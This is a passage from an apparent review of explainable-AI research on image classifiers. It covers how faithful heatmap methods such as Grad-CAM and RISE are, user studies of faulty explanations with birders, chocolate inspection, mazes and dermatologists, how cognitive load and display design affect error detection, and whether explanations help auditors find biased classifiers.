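Occlusion covers one part of the picture at a time and records the change in score. RISE covers random parts thousands of times and averages the results. Attention rollout traces how a transformer passes information between squares, from the first layer to the last. The region ensemble, the researchers' own method, combines three maps drawn on patches of similar pixels.

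Kuturin and colleagues report 12 passes out of 17 on edited photographs and eight out of 17 on generated images, but two of the 17 are the centre and edge controls. Of the 15 real methods, 12 passed on edited photographs, and the three that failed were all related to Grad-CAM. On generated images, the transformer version of Grad-CAM was significantly worse than random squares.

Several of the passes are weak. The weakest method that passed had an advantage of 0.045 on edited photographs, compared with 0.037 for the centre control. Occlusion works by blurring, so a test that also uses blur favours it. RISE had the largest advantage on edited photographs, but only five of its 200 maps contained any positive evidence. A display that colours only positive evidence would have been blank for the other 195.

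The maps that passed didn't always look right. Occlusion passed easily but scored only 0.256 for overlap with the edited region, while the centre control, a blob with no connection to the detector, scored 0.462. A moderator who judged the maps by whether they covered the edited object would often prefer the blob.

The results also changed with the detector. An earlier version called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and on that version no map beat the random one. Deleting regions reveals little when the score hardly changes. When the researchers tested that version again, filling the deleted regions with the average colour instead of blur, the advantage of their region-based methods changed sign. They did not repeat this check on the final detector or test whether any map helps a moderator.

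### Matching the heatmap to the network

Factories use classifiers to find defects on silicon wafers, and engineers may want a heatmap to check that a classifier has found the defect itself. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) proposed in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* that a heatmap is more faithful when its method uses the parts of the network that produce the decision. A standard vision transformer gathers evidence through attention between squares of the image, so attention rollout should suit it. Grad-CAM should suit convolutional networks and Swin, a transformer that keeps a similar grid of features.

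The team trained four networks three times each on wafer maps with nine classes, and tested 594 maps per network. They then ran two more checks using one trained version of each network. In the first they changed what filled the deleted pixels, and in the second they switched to photographs of manufactured products. The table gives the deletion AUC, where lower is better.

| Network and heatmap | Wafers, pixels set to zero | Wafers, pixels blurred | Product photographs |
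|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.770 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.700 | 0.509 |
| ResNet18 with attention, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.413 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.681 | 0.671 |
| RISE, range over the four networks | 0.091 to 0.130 | not given | 0.656 to 0.938 |

When pixels were set to zero, attention rollout did far better than Grad-CAM, although its network was the least accurate of the four. RISE beat every matched method, which suggests that Grad-CAM's poor scores were due to the method itself and not to the networks being impossible to explain.

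In the Grad-CAM maps for ResNet18, nearly the same red blob appeared in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect, a fault that no reviewer could spot in a single picture. The blob was in a different corner for DenseNet121, though the two networks were about equally accurate. Jia and colleagues checked for programming errors and found none. The correlation between the maps and the true position of the defects was 0.037 for ResNet18 and 0.015 for DenseNet121, compared with 0.318 for attention rollout.

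With blur instead of zeros, however, the order changed, and ResNet18 with Grad-CAM came first. Zeros are a reasonable choice for wafer maps, where a zero means background and so erases the defect, whereas blur mixes the defect with its neighbours and may leave enough of it for the classifier to recognise. But on the product photographs, Grad-CAM beat RISE for all three networks it was meant to suit, and attention rollout had the worst score of the four. Rollout's maps still overlapped best with the real defects, so they would have looked the most convincing to an engineer.

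Grad-CAM failed on the forgery detector, did badly on wafers with one kind of fill, and did comparatively well on product photographs. Jia and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on the combination of network, heatmap method and type of deletion. They compared the methods with RISE rather than with a random or central map, so their scores rank the methods but don't show that any of them beats a trivial control. A published pass on another classifier is weak evidence for a designer, who has to run the test again on the classifier in use.

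### Birders with faulty explanations

Deletion tests involve no reviewers. In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) studied how faulty explanations affect people. This study is separate from the radiologist study described earlier. They recruited 136 people, mainly through birding and conservation groups and an online panel filtered for related jobs. Using a six-bird test, they classed 83 as experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 as non-experts, who averaged 39%.

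Each participant saw 12 bird photographs. They first named the species unaided, then saw the AI's label and an explanation, and named the species again. They received no feedback. About half saw text explanations, and the others saw three comparison images without species names. Every participant saw three photographs for each combination of right or wrong label and correct or incorrect explanation, so the AI's label was right for half of the photographs.

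A text explanation counted as correct if it matched a field guide's description of the species the AI named, even when the AI named the wrong one. An accurate description of a goldfinch was therefore correct for a bird wrongly labelled American Goldfinch, while "a white belly and a grey head" was incorrect for a rightly labelled Cerulean Warbler because the species has no grey head. Comparison images counted as incorrect if at least two of the three showed a species other than the one the AI named.

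Neither kind of wrong explanation fits these definitions exactly. Software chose the comparison images whose features were closest to those of the new photograph, so even an incorrect set accurately showed which images were most similar according to the network's features. Some incorrect sets were also more helpful than correct ones. When the AI labelled a Tennessee Warbler "Orange-crowned Warbler", for example, all three comparison images showed the correct species.

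#### Following the AI and keeping one's own answer

The researchers measured two kinds of sensible behaviour. The first score is the share of cases in which people who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one. The second is the share in which people who started with the right answer kept it when the AI was wrong. The second score resembles a hit rate, but it covers only people whose first answer about the bird was right.

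Across all participants, correct explanations made people more likely to switch to a right label, but also to give up a right answer for a wrong label. Both effects were significant. Correct explanations seem to have made people more willing to accept the AI's labels in general, much as a shift in the criterion would. The table shows how much each score changed when the explanation was correct rather than incorrect, on a scale where 1 means always.

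| Group and format | Switching to a right label | Keeping a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, comparison images | about +0.15 | −0.28 |
| Experts, text | about +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Non-experts, comparison images | +0.26 | about 0 |
| Non-experts, text | +0.03 | little change |

The two expert figures marked "about" in the first column are derived from the published overall differences. According to one passage of the paper, non-experts switched to the right label more often when the explanation was incorrect, but this conflicts with these subgroup results.

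Experts who saw comparison images had the largest loss. When the AI was wrong, their score for keeping a right answer was 0.57 with incorrect images and 0.29 with correct ones. Spitzer and colleagues think consistency explains this. A correct set showed three birds of one species, which made the AI's label seem certain. Incorrect sets often mixed several species, so a birder could see that something was wrong. When the label was right, the incorrect images showed different species in 90% of cases, and this led people to reject good advice.

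Errors in text affected reliance less than errors in image sets, perhaps because a wrong colour in a sentence is harder to notice than three birds that don't match. Spitzer and colleagues warn against comparing the formats directly, though, because the text contained factual errors while the image sets contained inconsistencies.

In the text half of the study, reported in the workshop paper *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. Some texts began with "definitely" and "clearly", some with "might be" and "appears to be", and some with neither. Tone had no significant effect on either score. This is mild evidence against the suspicion, raised by the chest X-ray study, that assertive wording encourages trust. The 69 participants each read only four texts in each tone.

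#### Naming the right bird

The AI alone was right for 50% of the photographs. Subtracting the published gains from people's final accuracy gives their accuracy alone.

| Group and format | Alone | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, text | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts, comparison images | 45.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-experts, text | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts, comparison images | 8.3% | 43.0% |

Experts did better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone, whether the explanations were correct or incorrect. Non-experts could name hardly any of the birds. With correct explanations, they scored 48.8% with text and 49.3% with comparison images, close to the AI's own 50%, which they would have matched by copying every label. With incorrect explanations, they scored 42.9% and 36.7%. Most of the drop with comparison images probably occurred because non-experts stopped trusting correct AI labels,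 since they would have gotten few birds right without the AI.

In the regression by Spitzer and colleagues, only expertise had a significant direct effect on accuracy, so it doesn't support their claim that faulty explanations affect the human-AI team's performance for participants as a whole. As in the physicians' X-ray experiment, participants who doubted a wrong label but couldn't name the right answer got no credit, so the accuracy figures can't show how faulty explanations change the hit rate. The study also had no group that saw only the label.

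#### Verbal and visual thinkers

Participants also filled in a questionnaire on whether they prefer to process words or pictures. Among those who saw text, people with a verbal style had the highest final accuracy when the text was correct, at 63.5%, but this fell to 51.0% when it was incorrect. For people with a visual style, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 44.0%. Incorrect text apparently reduces accuracy more for people who prefer words.

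It would be a mistake to design displays around this result.

The percentages fit a group of only 16 verbal participants, so the drop amounts to 12 judgements out of 96. The published averages for verbal experts (60.7%) and verbal non-experts (50%) are also both below the 63.5% for the whole group, which can't be right if the same people are in all three. Spitzer and colleagues note that psychologists dispute whether cognitive styles are a sound concept.

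### When the display is the decision

One response to unfaithful heatmaps is to build classifiers that base their decisions on the evidence they display. For example, a classifier can choose the species with the most matched keypoints and show those matches on the screen, so there is no separate explanation that could get the count wrong. HiT, the classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), applies a similar idea to the squares into which a vision transformer divides an image. Its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, as expected if the maps reflect what the model learned.

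This is an advantage, but the features behind a matched part can still contain information from elsewhere in the picture, as they did in the classifiers that Tomczyk and colleagues tested. Developers still have to test such a model, but they have less to test than with a heatmap added afterwards.

An explanation can accurately describe how the classifier decided and still contain false statements about the bird. Pham and colleagues' classifier, for example, did use the description that wrongly gave the Blue Bunting a creamy white belly. Likewise, a keypoint classifier could match a leaf to a House Wren's wing and count the match as a vote, and the display would accurately show a dot on the leaf.

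Reviewers can take such errors as a warning, as they did with poor explanations of wrong advice in the chest X-ray study. If a developer edited the text to match the photograph without changing how the classifier decides, reviewers would lose that warning and a faithful explanation would become unfaithful. But the warning can also mislead, because a classifier can identify the right species from partly false evidence. Birders who saw mismatched comparison images rejected correct labels for this kind of reason.

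## How do mental effort and display design change what reviewers catch?

A faulty explanation can help reviewers catch an error only if they examine the explanation, which takes effort, so many designers try to make displays easier to read. These displays have helped people catch errors when they made the answer itself easier to check, but when they only drew attention to one spot, people worked faster and overlooked faults elsewhere.

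### Limited working memory

Working memory, where people hold and compare information for a few seconds, has room for about four separate items by a common estimate. Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s to improve teaching materials, starts from this limit. It separates the load that comes from the task itself from the load that comes from how it is presented.

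To tell a Marsh Wren from a House Wren, a reviewer has to remember what each species' head looks like and compare both with the photograph. This takes less mental effort for a birder who recognises the whole head at a glance. The display adds to the effort if the reviewer has to read a colour scale, work out which dots belong together, or switch between a paragraph and a picture. Both tasks use the same working memory, so a display that takes more effort to read leaves less of it for comparing the birds.

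The theory therefore predicts that a simpler display will help if people use the mental capacity it frees for the task. Sweller had learners in mind, who are supposed to use spare capacity to learn, but reviewers can also use it to finish sooner.

### Ratings, times and eye movements

Researchers can't observe cognitive load directly, so they usually measure it with a questionnaire such as NASA-TLX, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The questionnaire is inexpensive, but a high score for mental demand doesn't show whether the images or the heatmap made the task difficult. People also rate the work afterwards, and may give the answers they think the researchers want.

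Response time can be measured objectively, but it is hard to interpret. Reviewers may answer quickly because the check was easy or because they skipped it. They may take longer because they are comparing carefully, are confused or have more to read, as with the clinicians who spent more time on X-rays with text explanations without becoming more careful.

Eye trackers record fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. Many fixations can mean that a person is uncertain or has trouble finding a feature, and long ones can mean that the person has trouble understanding it. But people may also look longer at something because it interests them, and they can look straight at a fault without noticing it.

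In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye fixations of 76 dermatologists. Each diagnosed 16 magnified images of melanomas and harmless moles twice, first with an AI's diagnosis and then with an explanation added. The explanation marked regions of the image and named the features that dermatologists look for. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and harmless moles recognised, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

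The dermatologists had already seen the images when the explanations appeared, so some of the 2.8-point gain could come from a second look. The result also doesn't separate out the cases in which the AI was wrong. The eye-tracking result is more relevant to review. Dermatologists made more fixations on complex lesions and when they disagreed with the AI. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as higher cognitive load, but a hospital would want those extra fixations, since a disagreement is a good reason to look again. A display that removed them would score lower on cognitive load but might make review worse.

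### When a check is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people choose, not always consciously, whether to check an AI's answer. They weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In a simplified form of this account, a person checks when

p × B > C

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, B is the benefit of catching the error, and C is the cost of the check. An explanation reduces overreliance if it lowers C enough. The inequality also suggests that people will check less as classifiers improve. If the error rate falls from 20% to 2% and the benefit of catching an error stays the same, a check has to become ten times cheaper to remain worthwhile.

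Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five online studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four possible exits from a maze was the real one, rather than classify images. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. In some conditions, it also explained the suggestion with a coloured line along its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the line crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it could be certain of the error.

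In the first study, the mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in small ones. The line reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. The small-maze result fits the account, because people could solve those mazes about as easily as they could follow the line. The researchers had expected the line to help in medium mazes too.

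#### Highlighted and written paths

In the second study, another 170 people saw the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information as the line, including the illegal move through the wall, but a reader had to trace them step by step. In medium and large mazes, people accepted more wrong answers with written directions than with the line. Written directions worked no better than the AI's answer alone.

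The researchers recruited the written group later and compared it with the highlight group from the first study, so participants were not randomly assigned to a format. The result also doesn't show that heatmaps are better than text for reviewing pictures, because a path is unusually laborious to describe in writing, whereas the words "white eyebrow" can save a reviewer from searching the image.

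In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. Each of the 15 people who saw this version judged three wrong answers, and none of these 45 judgements accepted a wrong answer. But software that can detect the crossing can also identify the answer as wrong, so it could withhold it. A bird classifier's mistakes don't break a comparable rule, so software couldn't detect them this way.

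#### What people would pay for an explanation

Two more studies examined the effect of money. One paid 114 people a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. Four of the 16 mazes came with wrong suggestions, so perfect checking would have earned an average of 0.25 cents more per maze than accepting every suggestion at the low rate, and 12.5 cents more at the high rate.

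In the other study, 76 people repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for doing it with an explanation. After each choice, the offer moved towards the point at which the person had no preference. The credits someone would give up measured how much they valued the explanation. People gave up about 19 more credits (just under two cents) for a highlighted path than for a written one, and about 17 more for explanations in medium mazes than in small ones.

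The account explains the maze results well, but a coloured line in a maze fully justifies an exit, which is more than a heatmap does for the label "House Wren". Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that highlights for image classifiers give only partial information about the model and that their theory may not carry over. A reviewer can take in a red patch on a wren's head in a second but still has to find out whether House Wrens have white eyebrows, so the heatmap hasn't made the label much easier to check.

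### Faults in a chocolate factory

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) studied a task in which highlights do reduce the effort of checking. Participants inspected photographs of a mould with 81 chocolate bars in three rows and decided whether any bar was faulty. A highlight on a fault saves nearly all of the search, and participants can confirm the fault at a glance.

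The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its mistakes. Before each photograph, a message appeared for 1.5 seconds and described the chocolate as faulty or okay. Participants then had five seconds to view the photograph and press a key. They did one block of trials with only the message and another in which a red box also appeared whenever the message was "faulty". Half of them did the block with boxes first. Two-thirds of the moulds had a fault, and the AI worked properly in 70% of trials. The other 30% were split equally between trials in which the AI missed a fault, reported a fault in an intact mould, or correctly reported a fault but put the box in the wrong place.

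Two experiments each had 30 participants, mostly students. In the first, which used six kinds of fault, people overlooked about 4% of air bubbles and nuts but 45% of fractures. The second therefore used only fractures, on a mould with even lighting, and had 150 trials per block instead of 90. The table shows the results of the second experiment.

| Mould, message and box | Trials | Errors, no boxes | Errors, boxes | Seconds, no boxes | Seconds, boxes |
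|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, "faulty", box on the fault | 70 | 32.7% | 1.9% | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Faulty, "faulty", box elsewhere | 15 | 29.3% | 54.1% | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Faulty, "okay", no box | 15 | 43.1% | 50.9% | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Intact, "okay", no box | 35 | 2.8% | 2.2% | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Intact, "faulty", box on intact chocolate | 15 | 9.5% | 6.7% | 4.1 | 3.1 |

Overall, boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. But a box in the wrong place nearly doubled the error rate, from 29.3% to 54.1%. Both effects were statistically significant and also appeared in the first experiment. There, correct boxes cut the error rate from 19.3% to 5.0%, and misplaced boxes raised it from 17.2% to 27.4%. The other differences in error rates were not significant.

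Of the 100 faulty moulds in each block, people overlooked about 34 without boxes and 17 with them. Nearly all of those 17 were among the 30 moulds whose fault had no box on it. In the block without boxes, people overlooked only about 11 of the equivalent 30. The boxes therefore helped people find more faults overall, but people were more likely to miss faults outside the boxes.

#### Where people looked

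The researchers also tracked participants' eyes. When the box was in the wrong place, people looked at the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the fault in 53.6% of these trials, down from 74.9% without a box. Most of the extra errors therefore seem to have happened because people never looked at the fault, rather than because they saw it and dismissed it.

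Measuring response time alone would not have revealed this. People took about as long with a misplaced box as with none, but they spent part of that time examining intact chocolate inside the box. They apparently concluded that the AI had wrongly reported a fault and didn't search thoroughly for another reason for its message. Müller and colleagues point out that this can be sensible when a full search is laborious. Search times varied gradually from person to person, and few people stopped searching altogether.

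Even when there was nothing to highlight, people accepted a correct "okay" slightly faster in the block with boxes, perhaps because the absence of a box reassured them. The boxes didn't significantly increase the number of faults people overlooked after a wrong "okay", or change how often they looked at those faults.

#### Catching the AI's errors

Most of these gains did not come from catching the AI's mistakes. In the next table, the message is the prediction under review, so a hit is a decision that contradicts a wrong message. The table combines the published averages, weighted by number of trials, and d' and c are approximate.

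| Experiment and display | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, message only | 84.4% | 14.0% | 2.09 | 0.04 |
| First, message and boxes | 83.0% | 6.7% | 2.46 | 0.27 |
| Second, message only | 73.7% | 23.6% | 1.35 | 0.04 |
| Second, message and boxes | 71.2% | 8.5% | 1.93 | 0.41 |

Sensitivity rose in both experiments, but the hit rate didn't. The boxes stopped people from rejecting correct fault reports when they couldn't find the fault themselves. Grad-CAM likewise reduced false alarms on ImageNet pictures without raising the hit rate.

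In this table, the harm from misplaced boxes also appears as false alarms, because people rejected a correct message. In a factory, such a rejection sends a faulty product on to the customer. A manager needs to know both the hit rate and the number of faults that get through, since the two can move in different directions.

At the error rates in the second experiment, boxes would help people confirm the AI's correct fault reports if at least 45% of those boxes were in the right place. The threshold is only a rough guide, because people would probably behave differently if they saw misplaced boxes that often. Some real heatmaps would fall below even this threshold, such as the wafer maps with the same red blob in the corner of every picture.

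Other features of the experiment limit how far its results apply. The box was neat and centred, unlike a typical heatmap, and faults were far more common than on most production lines. Any irregularity in the chocolate was a fault, so a person who found one didn't have to interpret it, whereas a reviewer comparing two wrens would have to interpret any difference they found.

### Does a lighter display improve oversight?

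In the chocolate experiment, reviewers mostly used the effort saved by less demanding displays to finish sooner. The argument for such displays depends on reviewers using that effort to examine the prediction more closely. Boxes on chest X-rays also made physicians quicker to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and people who found keypoints fairly easy to understand still accepted most of the wrong predictions.

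The maze tasks are the best evidence that a display that is easier to follow can reduce overreliance. They showed this effect because anyone who followed the display also checked the answer. A heatmap comes close to this when the reviewer only has to decide whether a fault is really at the marked spot, but not when two species look alike and the reviewer needs a fact about one of them that isn't on the screen.

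The quality of an explanation matters more when the task is harder. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance only when the task was hard. In the chocolate experiments, harder faults increased the benefit of a correct box from 14 to 31 percentage points, but also increased the harm from a misplaced box from 10 to 25 points. Vasconcelos and colleagues could not have seen this increase in harm because they used only explanations that accurately traced the AI's path.

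Making displays harder in the hope that people will think more would be just as wrong. The written maze directions took more effort and did not improve error detection. A better goal is a display that saves reviewers time on correct predictions and leaves them willing to spend it on wrong ones. Researchers can test for this by reporting response times separately for correct and wrong predictions, together with H and F.

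### Design choices

Few experiments have changed one feature of a display, kept everything else the same, and measured error detection. Most of the evidence on design concerns speed, preference or recognition.

#### Number of items

Explanations can easily contain more than people can hold in working memory. Some list named features drawn from more than a thousand labels. Panigrahi and colleagues gave people a slider to hide the less important items, and 12 of their 24 participants said it made explanations less overwhelming. Some people started with the full list and removed items, while others started with a few and added more. The study did not measure whether people caught errors, so these results are evidence only about comfort.

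The best evidence on error detection is about which items to show rather than how many. When Nguyen and colleagues included rival species in the row of comparison images without changing the number of images, people caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. A designer who cut the row to a single House Wren image would reduce mental effort but also remove the Marsh Wren image that could reveal the error.

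Showing a few items can also lead reviewers to think there is nothing else to find. Müller and colleagues mention another of their studies, in which some moulds had several faults and the AI highlighted only some of those faults. A small group of participants stopped looking once they saw a highlighted fault.

#### Colour scale

In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) measured whether people could judge the AI's predictions. They use a framework called Cognitive Understanding of Explanations (CUE) to distinguish between how clearly people can see an explanation, how easily they can take it in, and how well it helps them reason about the model. Colour mainly affects how clearly they can see it.

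In the test, 455 online workers each saw 16 pictures, with heatmaps in three colour scales. Two of the scales run from blue to red, and the third, Cividis, was designed for people with colour vision deficiency. Participants judged whether the AI's prediction was correct, then rated their confidence, their effort and how efficiently they could work.

They were right 51.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing, although their average confidence was 73%. The published rates of correct answers, 69.6% for one kind of prediction and 33.2% for the other, give a d' of about 0.08. Labarta and colleagues report no significant differences in performance between the colour scales, but the tests they list compare people with and without a visual impairment, not the scales. Accuracy was also close to chance, and a clearer colour scale can't help much if the heatmap contains almost no information about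 whether the label is right.

Colour did seem to affect how the task felt. The 78 participants who reported a visual impairment, most of them colour-blind, were less confident than the others and found the work harder. The gap between the groups in perceived efficiency was smallest with a plain blue, white and red scale and larger with Cividis, which is meant to be more accessible. These are average ratings from a mixed group, so they don't show which scale suits a particular impairment. They are a good reason to test a display with the people who will use it, even if its palette is designed to be accessible.

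#### Shape of the highlighted region

Most heatmaps have soft edges that don't follow the outline of anything in the picture. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) uses whole shapes instead. It finds connected regions of similar brightness, such as a clock face or a field in a satellite image, then greys out different combinations of them to estimate how much each one contributes to the prediction. It can also describe a region in simple terms, such as "small circle" or "large elongated structure".

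In one user study, 43 people tried to name the object in a picture while seeing only the part that an explanation method had marked as most important. They succeeded 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with shapes, and 85.6% and 81.6% with two other methods. When people saw the full pictures and compared the explanations side by side, they chose shapes as the best explanation 60.1% of the time and Grad-CAM 15.2% of the time.

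The researchers also claim that shapes imposed the lowest cognitive load, because they had the shortest median decision time, 6.78 seconds. But their statistical analysis found no significant difference in decision time between the methods, so the claim has little support. The study also did not measure error detection. Regions did well if they revealed the object, so a region that clearly shows a wren would do well even if the classifier had chosen the wrong species.

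Older research on medical images suggests that the shape of a marker can affect what people miss. In an experiment by Krupinski and colleagues, described by Müller and colleagues, people looked for tumours in radiological images. When a full circle marked an area, they found more tumours inside it but fewer outside it than when the marker was a dashed circle or two bars. A crisp outline may therefore make a correct highlight more useful and a misplaced one more harmful. Nobody has yet tested this with the shapes from Prabhakaran and colleagues.

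#### Interactive controls

Besides sliders, Panigrahi and colleagues tried two other kinds of control on mock-up explanations of bird predictions. One added details, such as the name of a body part, when the user pointed at something. The other let users edit the picture, for example by turning a red wing blue, and see whether the prediction and its explanation changed.

Participants preferred the pop-up details to a static display and to the editing tool. They also found it easiest to connect the marked areas with named body parts when using the pop-ups. Half of them found editing overwhelming. The tool had six features with two options each, so a user could create 64 versions of one bird, and several parts of the explanation could change at once. In 61 of 72 trials, participants coped by changing one feature at a time and restoring it before trying another.

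Six people also used editing to correct their own misreading of a static chart, a benefit the preference ratings don't capture. Of these controls, only editing could show a reviewer what would happen to the label without the white eyebrow. But participants in the study had to find the most and least important parts of the bird according to the explanation, not decide whether the label was right.

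The closest test of whether interactivity helps users detect errors comes from the bird tool that let them choose which patches the classifier compared. Choosing patches took extra work, but users didn't catch more errors.

#### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A designer can also ask reviewers for their own answer before showing the classifier's label. A birder who has already written "Marsh Wren" will notice a conflict when the screen shows "House Wren". Someone who sees the label first is more prone to confirmation bias.

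The closest evidence concerns "cognitive forcing", designs that make people think before they can rely on an AI, for example by making them wait for its explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. The designs seem to have made people more inclined to reject answers, whether right or wrong. In the same experiment, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so users' ratings would again have misled designers.

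None of the image-review experiments described so far isolates the effect of answering before seeing the AI's output. The birders who saw faulty explanations and the neurosurgeons who read brain scans all gave an unaided answer first, so there was no group to compare them with. In the chocolate experiments, the AI's message always came before the photograph. A direct test would give two groups the same predictions and explanations, and ask only one group to answer beforehand.

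The benefit would probably depend on expertise. The non-expert birders could name hardly any species without help, so they would have learned almost nothing from a conflict between their first answer and the AI's. Such a conflict would give the experts a much better reason to look again.

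## Can explanations help an auditor find a systematic fault in a model?

A systematic fault appears as a pattern across many images, including some that the model labels correctly. In a well-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on a biased set of husky and wolf photographs, and it learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. To find this fault, an auditor has to notice that the classifier relies on snow both when its labels are right and when they are wrong.

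Ribeiro and colleagues asked people whether they trusted a classifier that used snowy backgrounds to tell wolves from huskies, before and after showing them explanations. The explanations helped people detect the bias. Later experiments support this for faults as visible as a snowy background. People did worse when the labels looked right or when they had not been told what to look for.

### Learning to predict a biased classifier

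Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether people had learned how a classifier behaves, rather than asking about trust. Participants studied five images, each with the classifier's label and, in most groups, a heatmap. They then predicted the classifier's label for seven new images. They went through this cycle three times and could look back at the studied images during each test. The new images had no heatmaps because a heatmap can reveal the label to someone who has learned nothing about the classifier.

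The study recruited 1,150 online workers and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed its checks, about 30 per group. Each person did one task with one display. Some saw only the labels, and others saw one of six kinds of heatmap. A control group saw a heatmap of eye-catching regions unrelated to the classifier.

The usefulness score compares people who studied K images with explanations to people who studied the same number without them:

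usefulness after K images = agreement with the classifier, with explanations / agreement with the classifier, without explanations

The score is based on how often people agree with the classifier, whether or not its label is right. People who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps agreed with the husky classifier 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time in the three tests, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people who had seen only labels. Dividing the first group's rates by the second's gives ratios of about 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34. The overall score, the area under the curve through these ratios, is 1.34. A score above 1 means the explanations helped.

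The husky task used a classifier with the snow bias. Half of the labels shown were wrong, so people who only named the animal would have predicted badly. The leaf task used two plant families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape, so they had to learn which veins or edges the classifier relied on. The fox task used kit foxes and red foxes, which an ordinary ImageNet classifier often confuses, and half of the labels were again wrong.

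| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradients times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Eye-catching regions (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's predictions on the husky task, as did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on the leaf task. No heatmap helped on the fox task, where Grad-CAM, the best method for huskies, scored lowest. The gains on leaves were smaller partly because people could learn much of the rule from the labels alone. Without heatmaps, they reached 78.6% agreement in the last test.

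The husky result fits Müller's review, which found heatmaps most helpful for tasks such as bias detection. However, a person can learn to predict that the classifier will answer "wolf" for every animal on snow without concluding that it is unfit for use, as an auditor must.

### Why heatmaps didn't help with foxes

Colin and colleagues tested three possible reasons for the difference between the tasks. The first, a difference in how faithful the heatmaps were, did not explain why they failed for foxes when faithfulness was measured by deletion tests. On the husky and leaf tasks, the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure.

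The complexity of the heatmaps didn't explain the failure on foxes either. The researchers estimated complexity from how well each heatmap compressed as an image file, and they did find that simpler heatmaps were more useful on the husky task.

The usefulness of heatmaps did correlate with how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, according to an automatic measure that approximates human judgements of similarity. Snow and grass look different, so a person who knows which region the classifier used can also see what it detected there. On a leaf, a heatmap can direct attention to a vein or an edge that a layperson would otherwise ignore. With foxes, the heatmap may mark the ears in both classes without indicating whether the classifier relied on their shape, size or colour.

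This plausibly explains why heatmaps help with bias but not with look-alike classes, and it agrees with the results for dogs and birds. But it is based on only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways. The fox classifier may not have followed any rule that a person could learn from 15 pictures.

### Right labels and suspicious heatmaps

An audit ends with a decision about whether to use the classifier, which is harder to score than a prediction of its labels. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for three of the classifiers.

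| Classifier | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on mislabelled pictures | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People were mostly doubtful about the classifier that relied on the background, but some still recommended it. With integrated gradients, its median rating was no lower than the sound classifier's. For each kind of heatmap, most people reported that it hadn't highlighted the part of the picture they expected, but they didn't consistently act on this warning.

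Participants rejected the classifier trained on mislabelled pictures more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its labels were wrong. The heatmaps would have been little help. In a separate test with pictures of birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps that two networks produced for the same picture, one trained with the picture's correct label and the other with a wrong label. The heatmaps scored between 0.73 and 0.99 for similarity, where 1 means identical.

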